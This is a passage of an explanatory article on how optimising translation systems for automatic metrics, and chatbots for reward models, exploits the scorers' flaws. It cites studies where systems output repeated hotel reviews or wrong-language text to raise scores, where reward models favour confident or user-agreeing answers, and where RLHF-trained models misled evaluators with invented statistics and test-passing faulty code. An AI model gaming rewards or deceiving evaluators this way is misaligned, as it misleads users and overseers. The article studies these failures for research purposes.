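Flamich and colleagues say it is well known that optimising a system for a metric such as BLEU makes its translations more natural at first and can then make them much less natural. They connect this to the conflict between accuracy and naturalness among the best possible systems. But two experiments with neural systems, published in 2021 and 2023, found that optimising for BLEU changed little.

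One of these experiments also gives the best evidence that optimisation can help. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, used MBR with 1,000 candidates per sentence and had professional translators mark the errors. They compared several metrics, including BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings and compares a translation with a reference without using the source. These are some of the results for English–German:

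| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

MBR with BLEU or chrF mostly chose translations close to the ordinary output, because common wording is most likely to match the other candidates. Such wording can be too literal. Where a German text said an outbreak came "mit Ansage", the system wrote "with announcement", while two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue".

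MBR with BLEURT selected translations with less common wording and significantly fewer penalty points. Major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58, major omissions from 18 to 7, and major cases of awkward style from 66 to 46, so both meaning and style improved. But BLEURT greatly exaggerated the improvement, scoring these translations above the human translation even though the human translation had less than a quarter of their penalty points.

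The same method made the translations of a smaller, weaker model worse. MBR raised the model's BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but professional ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. Reranking lowered ratings even with the larger model, from 4.47 for its ordinary output to 4.05 and 3.44 for the candidates chosen by two quality estimation metrics. Some of those candidates had nothing to do with the source. Freitag and colleagues point out that MBR offers some protection against this, because an unrelated sentence is unlike the other candidates, while reranking scores each candidate on its own.

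### A hotel review for every sentence

Training a translation system on a metric can do more damage than using the metric to choose among candidate translations, because the system can learn to write sentences it would otherwise almost never produce. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems in the usual way and then continued with minimum risk training. Like reinforcement learning, this method makes high-scoring translations more likely. They tried six metrics in six translation directions.

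Training an English–German system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. The system had learned to translate many different English sentences as the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. Two almost identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference translation was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

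The review is clumsy and repetitive, and it contains "hilfehilfsbereit", which is not a German word, so the metric was not rewarding good prose over correct meaning. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the system's training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suspect that BLEURT did not penalise them because its own training data came partly from the same texts. Another metric, BARTScore, uses a language model's probabilities, and a system optimised for it learned to output "Mallorca!" over and over.

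Systems that translated into English didn't collapse when trained on BLEURT, and neither did systems trained on COMET. Training the English–German system on COMET raised its COMET score by 13% and lowered its BLEU score by 15%. The lower BLEU score doesn't show that the translations got worse, since BLEU also fell in the 2021 experiment when professionals saw an improvement. Yan and colleagues didn't collect human ratings, so they couldn't tell whether the translations had got better or worse.

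### Gains that people don't see

By 2024, MBR with a single metric no longer reliably improved translations. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each segment. Annotators marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Choosing candidates with a single metric raised scores on that metric and on similar ones, but the annotators generally saw no improvement over Gemini's ordinary output and in some cases found the chosen translations significantly worse.

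The results by type of text show where MBR with MetricX went wrong. The figures are MQM penalty points, so lower is better:

| Texts | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, MBR | Fluency, ordinary | Fluency, MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.65 | 1.63 | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| English–German reviews | 2.32 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| English–German social media | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| English–German speech | 1.77 | 2.44 | 1.21 | 0.48 |
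| Chinese–English news | 3.03 | 3.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 1.23 | 2.36 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.38 | 2.19 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR may favour fluent but inaccurate candidates. The table's MetricX results only partly support this, since accuracy got worse in six of the seven rows but fluency improved in only three. Each row covers a fairly small sample with one rater per translation, so the individual differences are uncertain.

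One Chinese review fits their explanation well. A customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller says not yet, but it can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX chose a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The annotator gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. MetricX predicted a total of only 0.26, lower than the 0.66 it predicted for the ordinary translation, which had no accuracy errors. This version of MetricX doesn't use the source, so an invented detail that appears in many candidates can improve a translation's score.

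Kovacs and colleagues think MBR helped in 2021 but not in 2024 because older systems gained mostly in fluency and style, and language models already write well enough to leave little room for such gains. That is probably part of the explanation, but the 2021 MBR translations also had fewer mistranslations and omissions. The two studies also used different metrics and numbers of candidates.

High scores could also be less informative when translations contain few errors. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes WMT's 2024 test as nearly solved for widely used languages. Differences in xCOMET scores on that test therefore depend more on which wording the metric scores higher than on errors.

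### Metric interference and the WMT24 ranking

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for evaluating a system with the metric used to optimise it, or with a related one. They studied Tower, a language model built for translation, and used MBR with COMET to choose among 20 candidate translations. For English–Chinese, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new translations more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn against that interpretation here. Scores on xCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX also improved, but BLEURT fell slightly and chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

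LLM judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

The effect was milder when metrics only selected the training data. For each of several metrics, Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples that the metric had picked from 10 million. Each model did especially well on the metric that had picked its data, but it also scored higher than a model trained on random examples on most other metrics. A metric that only filters training data has less influence on any one translation than a metric used to choose the final translation.

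Interference distorted the automatic ranking at WMT's 2024 competition. Automatic scores put a version of Tower that used MBR with COMET first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters didn't always agree. For English–Chinese, for example, they put GPT-4 first. This happened even though the organisers based their automatic ranking on MetricX and CometKiwi rather than COMET.

The organisers were more cautious the next year. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that used MBR or reranking, and said that the human ranking would replace it. The 2025 comparison of metrics suggests the warning was justified, since COMET did worse than BLEU until the organisers left out the systems tuned to metrics. WMT's 2026 plan to have people judge nearly all the systems should also make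 the final ranking less dependent on metrics.

### "Mending the Holes"

Many languages have few human translations to train on, so developers would like to train with only source texts and a quality estimation metric. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried this with reinforcement learning, mainly on LLaMAX, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The reward was the MetricX score, computed without a reference translation.

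Training raised the share of the model's translations that were in the wrong language from 8% to 92%. MetricX measures whether a translation matches the source, but not whether it is in the requested language. In one example, the model had to translate an English sentence into Chinese, and a Korean translation scored −2.4 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best.

A much smaller model learned the stranger trick of writing every translation twice. MetricX can also work with a reference, which developers add after the translation in the same input, so it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The larger models never did this.

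Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. A language detector gives the lowest possible score, −25, to any translation in the wrong language. For the rest, the reward is

r = MetricX score + 20 × word alignment score

The word alignment score is high if most words in the source have a counterpart in the translation and the reverse, so it penalises both omissions and additions. The table shows the effect of each part of the reward. spBLEU is a version of BLEU for many languages, and the xCOMET figures give the lowest possible score to translations in the wrong language:

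| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (reference: 62) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With only the language check, xCOMET rose by five points while spBLEU fell by more than three. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to added content. Anyone evaluating this model with xCOMET alone would have missed the problem and preferred the model to the final version.

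The word alignment check could reward the model for leaving source words untranslated, because a copied word aligns perfectly with itself. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second detector to find text that mixes languages. Each correction dealt with a fault they had already noticed, so the final reward may have others they missed.

Still, the final model was clearly better than the original. Gemini 3 Flash scored the translations using a reference, and the average over more than 1,400 translation directions rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. People also compared the two models in two language pairs. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the final model in 42% of cases and the original in about 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and about 10%. The rest were ties.

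### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The most common advice, to evaluate with a metric that played no part in the optimisation, gives weak protection on its own. If the two metrics share a fault, their agreement doesn't show that a translation is good. Kovacs and colleagues report that annotators rated the translations chosen by MetricX's quality estimation version below the ordinary ones, but six other versions of MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi scored the chosen translations higher. Most learned metrics are trained on similar human ratings, and many start from the same pretrained language model. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained model gave especially similar results.

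A very different kind of metric isn't necessarily better. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, spBLEU detected the problem that xCOMET missed, but in 2021 BLEU had fallen by nine points while the translations improved. Pombal and colleagues measured how well metrics agreed with people about whether the 2024 Tower system or a competitor was better. COMET, the metric Tower's developers had optimised for, scored 0.828, and none of the alternatives tested did better. MetricX scored 0.822, xCOMET 0.820 and chrF only 0.596. This result covers only one optimised system.

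Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns how COMET scores normally relate to other metrics' scores, then uses those other scores to predict what COMET would have given without interference. MintAdjust also scored 0.828. Among the strongest systems it scored 0.685 to COMET's 0.678, too small a gain to make the automatic ranking trustworthy.

Combining metrics during optimisation has better support. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Annotators found these translations significantly better than the ordinary output across the six language pairs. The method works if the metrics make different mistakes. They did with the seller's answer, where COMET and CometKiwi scored the invented stock shortage lower than the correct translation. Yan and colleagues stopped the hotel reviews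 from appearing by training on BLEURT together with COMET or another metric. Giving ordinary training about half the weight also worked, as it limits how far the system can move towards the metric. But they used only metrics to evaluate both remedies.

A single metric can still be useful if people check the result. Direct Quality Optimization, a method described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a multilingual system on the preferences of a quality estimation model. Its developers report improvements in every language the system covers, including those left out of this training, and they confirmed this with human evaluation.

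Human evaluation is the most reliable of these remedies, but the raters need to judge translations made after the optimisation. Metrics are trained on ratings of ordinary translations, and an optimised system may produce output unlike anything raters have scored, such as a hotel review in place of a news report. Kovacs and colleagues suggest collecting new ratings of optimised translations and training a metric on them. They expect this to be expensive, and the new metric might work only for the system and method that produced those translations.

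## Do reward models for chatbots make the same mistakes?

Developers who optimise a translation system for a metric risk rewarding the metric's mistakes, and chatbot developers run the same risk when they train on a reward model's scores. Usually, people first compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict those choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

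Reward models sometimes score a well-presented wrong answer above a correct one. Length, formatting and a confident tone matter more than grammar, which is seldom the reason because almost all chatbot answers are fluent. Length and formatting affect the best recent reward models much less than those of 2024, but these models still give lower scores to correct answers that sound unsure, and they often favor answers that agree with users who are wrong.

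### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer gets a number r, its reward, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

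Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot about aspirin before an operation. One answer is a smooth paragraph that wrongly recommends it, and the other is a clumsy sentence that correctly says to avoid it. Raters notice the error 40% of the time and then choose the correct answer. Otherwise they choose the smooth one, which therefore wins 60% of comparisons. The rewards that fit this result best put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Other assumptions give different results:

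| Raters who notice the error | What the other raters do | Wrong answer wins | Lead of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Choose the smooth answer | 60% | 0.41 |
| 40% | Choose at random | 30% | −0.85 |
| 55% | Choose the smooth answer | 45% | −0.20 |
| 70% | Choose the smooth answer | 30% | −0.85 |

So raters can miss many errors without harm if those who miss an error choose at random, or if slightly more than half of them notice it. In the first row, more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. Optimisation then makes things worse, because a program that always picks the answer with the higher reward would recommend aspirin every time, although four raters in ten had caught the mistake.

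### Two fields that rarely cite each other

COMET also learned to score text from human judgements. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and metrics do much the same job, but that researchers in the two fields work separately and repeat each other's mistakes. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of citations in reward model papers were to their own field, compared with 15% to 20% in metrics papers.

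The count placed a cited paper in the reward model field if its title or abstract contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Those words also appear in research on robots and games, so the 40% is probably too high. The count would also have missed any evaluation paper that didn't use the word "metric". But reward model papers mostly cited machine learning conferences and journals rather than those on language, so the separation is probably real.

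Gehrmann also ran two experiments. The first used RewardBench-M, a test for reward models that includes pairs of translations. The task is to pick the translation that people had rated higher. The test's developers hadn't tried a translation metric, so Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of CometKiwi on the hard pairs. It has 550 million parameters, far fewer than the two models that had done best:

| Scorer | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
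|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi beat both models only for English–Chinese. For English–German, it beat GPT-4o and nearly matched Aya. For translations into English, it lost to both and scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. All the scores are whole percentages, so there may be only about 100 pairs per direction, and a lead of six or seven points could be chance. GPT-4o and Aya are also general language models rather than dedicated reward models. The experiment supports trying metrics on such tests, but it doesn't show that metrics are generally better.

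The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries. The judges had to decide whether a summary's content could be traced to the article, which is close to adequacy. A metric trained on SEAHORSE's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, while none of the language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got above 0.50.

That comparison may be unfair to the language models. They matched the human label in 70% to 74% of cases, and the human raters agreed with one another in 73%. So the models may be about as good as another person, while the trained metric had the advantage of learning how these particular raters decide.

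Gehrmann doesn't want the fields to merge. If developers used the same scorers to train and evaluate chatbots, the evaluation would share the faults of the training, as happened when translation systems were tested with the metric they had been optimised for.

### What people miss in chatbot answers

The invented raters noticed 40% of errors, and real raters also miss many. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Other workers rated the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

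The study also included something close to the halo-effect test that WMT never ran. Some of the texts were answers to a different request. This made them off topic but didn't make their facts any less true, and workers were told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in these texts, apparently because their poor opinion of an answer affected their judgment of a quality they were supposed to rate separately.

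Hosking and colleagues then had the models answer in either an assertive or a cautious tone. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowd workers thought they contained more. The researchers could see the tone and knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

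Assertiveness correlated with the quality ratings at 0.68. Fluency could hardly affect the ratings, because fewer than 1% of the texts had fluency errors. Chatbots rarely write the bad English that used to help readers spot a bad translation, so people seem to rely on how confident an answer sounds.

People also tend to prefer longer answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added length and formatting to the model as variables alongside the chatbots' strengths. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of 0.019 to 0.031. Under this model, an answer one unit longer on LMSYS's normalised scale would win about 56% of votes against an otherwise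 equal one.

Adjusting for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS notes that long answers may also have better content, such as worked reasoning. The adjustment can remove credit for that content too, so the new ranking isn't a pure measure of substance.

Developers can also tune models specifically to win votes. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised for human preference, and the site changed its rules after complaining that Meta should have made this clearer, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more biases, which the operators began correcting in May 2026. In battles that start partway through an ordinary chat, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same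 company as the model used earlier in the chat.

### Do reward models learn these preferences?

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models. Their opening example has three answers about Schrödinger's cat, with the rewards that one model gave them:

| Answer | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Says the cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" instead | No | 4.47 |
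| The wrong sentence with a clause added about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

A one-word difference made the answer wrong but hardly changed the score, as with the missing "not" in the aspirin translation. The extra clause raised the reward by 0.19 without correcting the mistake. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this reward model predicts that people will prefer the longer wrong answer to the correct one about 54% of the time.

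The full test has correct and wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In "easy" ones, the correct answer is longer or more formatted, and in "hard" ones, the wrong answer is. The hard comparisons are like discordant pairs in translation, because the answer with better content has the less impressive style.

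The reward model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct answer in 46.6% of hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. On hard comparisons in maths and code, the figure was about 30%. Translation metrics mostly did better on discordant pairs, perhaps because they could compare each translation with a source or reference.

A year later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raised the hard score to 93.5%. The team kept the Bradley–Terry formula and changed the training data. People checked some of the comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models used those judgements as examples for checking or filtering millions more, producing 26 million curated comparisons. For the best model, the team added comparisons that had failed the checks, with the preferred answer switched.

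The older data still produces the older bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that its researchers built from Gemma 2 and trained on Skywork's earlier comparisons:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B with Skywork's earlier data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
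| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B with switched comparisons | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The underlying language model matters as well, since the same data gave 70.1% with Qwen3 8B and 86.5% with Llama 3.1 8B.

A smaller experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggests that human labels are more useful when labelers know what a good answer needs and check the answers with tools. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several tests. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. Telling people what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and also requiring them to look up facts with a search engine and have code run raised it to 74.2. In the invented case, this would be like raising the share of raters who notice the error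 from 40% to more than half.

### What the 2026 tests found

A reward model that does well on RM-Bench may still treat length incorrectly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork V2 series, on school maths problems. They compared wrong answers averaging 184 words with correct answers of about the same length and with correct answers padded to 477 words.

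The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did better when the correct answer was long. Padding a correct answer made several of the newer models more likely to choose a wrong one. Those newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

Confidence had a more consistent effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it expressed no doubt. A chatbot trained on such scores would be rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it was right. Assertive answers misled Hosking's crowd workers in a similar way.

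The models also tended to favor answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues chose questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the models favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. DeBERTa had the highest rate, but a much newer model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. Translation metrics have no real counterpart to this error, because their input doesn't include the reader's opinion of what the text should say.

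Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and doubt by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation of the text. This didn't work for agreement with users, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, correcting for length raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

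*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push optimisation towards another, since reward models rely on several related surface features at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers such features as the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Developers who fix these one at a time may be in the same position as those who trained a translation system on MetricX and then had to correct each new way of gaming the metric.

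### When a chatbot learns from approval

These tests measure the reward model, but people use the chatbot trained with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after such training. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

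For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests. They chose this rule because the evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
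|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more outputs after training, but hardly more of the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The fault was in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself, because when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong.

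The evaluators judging answers to the questions had the passages in front of them, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely largely on the argument, almost like someone reading a translation without the source. After training, the arguments contained contradictions less often and supported wrong answers with more convincing invented statistics or selective quotations.

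The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so good presentation can't explain the result here. The evaluators resorted to running simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. Training favoured whatever passed the check, which meant persuasive prose for the questions and passing simple tests for the programs.

Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and acknowledge that they didn't vary the evaluators' skill. Three minutes is also much less time than a careful expert would take. The size of the effect may be quite different for today's chatbots and for people who have time and tools to check.

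Other researchers have asked how far developers can optimise for a reward model before the results get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices and optimised a language model for the proxy. At first the gold score rose too, but with further optimisation it fell.

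Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit the reward model's mistakes. More data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the limit by only about 41% even if K is large enough. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

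Neither study covers the aspirin case. Aouad and colleagues allow for noisy choices, but in their theory the better answer still wins more than half the time, so the noise averages out. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, a million comparisons will train the reward model to score that answer higher. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and if it gives confident answers higher scores, greater confidence will show up as an improvement in the experiment.

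### Where the parallel weakens

Many chatbot requests, such as career advice or help with a speech, have nothing like a source text to check the answer against. The studies that measured how often reward models or people chose wrong answers mostly used questions whose answers researchers could check. Such errors could well be more common when nobody can check the answer, but those studies can't establish that.

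Chatbot users also care about style. The source largely determines how long a translation should be, and added content usually counts as an error. A chatbot's user may prefer a longer answer because it explains more, or want headings to find things quickly. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on three sets of answer pairs. In the hard pairs from RM-Bench, the more elaborate answer is worse. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities, including length and assertiveness. The third set uses Arena votes in which people chose the shorter or plainer answer. A reward model that always penalised length might do well on the RM-Bench and Arena pairs and still annoy users who wanted detail.

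Some chatbot tasks don't need a learned judge of quality. Developers can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known result, or run a program's tests, and use the outcome as the reward. A wrong answer to a maths problem fails this check however confident it sounds. But the check has to be thorough. The model whose programs misled Wen's evaluators had also been trained using automatic tests, but only two simple ones per problem, while the full set averaged 34.

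## Does scoring separate errors or criteria make reward models more reliable?

Few of the questions people ask a chatbot have answers that can be checked automatically. Developers have therefore tried judging each answer on several smaller questions, much as translation evaluators replaced one overall rating with marked errors. The evidence from translation that this helps is limited, because raters' expertise mattered more than error marking in Freitag and colleagues' study. Better evidence comes from experiments that trained models on rewards split by error or criterion.

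### Three ways to split a reward

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried the design closest to MQM. Crowd workers read a model's answers to factual questions alongside the passages the answers should have drawn on. They marked phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked false or unverifiable statements, and noted missing information. The researchers then trained one reward model for each kind of fault and combined them:

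reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness

The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, and the factuality model does the same for each whole sentence. The completeness model gives the entire answer one score. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the trained model close to the original.)

The same workers also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used these preferences to train an ordinary reward model as a baseline. On 200 test questions, the model trained on marked errors gave answers in which people found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text than in those of the model trained on preferences. Its answers were also more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. People preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

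Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular question. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

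The researchers tested this on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations for which 262 physicians helped to write criteria. Meeting a criterion can add up to 10 points or, if it describes a fault, subtract up to 10. These results are for models whose judge gave a single mark:

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
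| A rubric that an LLM wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that an LLM wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, but a reference answer alone provided about two-thirds of the largest gain. HealthBench also scores answers by criteria, which suits a model trained on criteria. The baseline was a general LLM giving marks, not a reward model trained on human preferences.

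Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a large model read each user's instruction with several answers of varying quality and list the ways an answer could fail. Each one became a yes/no question with a weight from 0 to 100. The large model then scored answers on each question, with help from a program where one could check the item exactly. The weighted average of these scores determined which of two answers a smaller model was trained to prefer.

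One example was a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. With a checklist for whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was accurate and complete, the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

| Source of the preferences used in training | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
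|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| The same judge without checklists | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists did better than the same judge without them on all four tests. They also beat Skywork on InFoBench and FollowBench, which measure how well answers meet the requirements in an instruction, but did worse than Skywork on the two tests that compare whole answers. Skywork picked the safer of two answers 93.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for checklists. The paper's title is therefore too strong, especially since this Skywork model was older than the ones that later did well on RM-Bench.

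### One dangerous error under three rules

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot how to prepare for an operation. One answer is polished but recommends aspirin, which the hospital forbids. The other is clumsy and leaves things out, but gets the aspirin right. A rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Polished answer | Clumsy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says not to take aspirin | No | Yes |
| Says when to stop eating | Yes | Yes |
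| Says what to bring | Yes | No |
| Is well organised | Yes | No |
| Is reassuring | Yes | No |

The better answer depends on how the developer combines the five verdicts:

| Rule | Polished answer | Clumsy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the criteria | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Penalty of 2 for the aspirin error, 1 for any other failure | −2 | −3 |
| Penalty of 5 for the aspirin error, 1 for any other failure | −5 | −3 |
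| Average, but 0 if the answer has a critical error | 0 | 0.4 |

Splitting the score exposes the error, but the dangerous answer still gets the higher average. Penalties put the safe answer ahead only if the penalty for the aspirin error is larger than the penalties for all the safe answer's minor failures combined. With ten minor criteria instead of four, even a penalty of 5 might be too small. MQM's five-error limit guards against this.

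The rule also works only if the judge notices the error. If the judge misses it, the polished answer gets full marks. Under both the 5-point penalty and the rule about critical errors, the polished answer scores higher on average if the judge misses the error more than 40% of the time.

Rewarding good text creates another way to make up for an error. In Wu and colleagues' formula, a false sentence lowers the score by 0.5 and a true one raises it by 0.5, so one true sentence cancels a false one. MQM only subtracts points, so a translator can't offset a mistranslation by writing more.

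### Does the rule matter in training?

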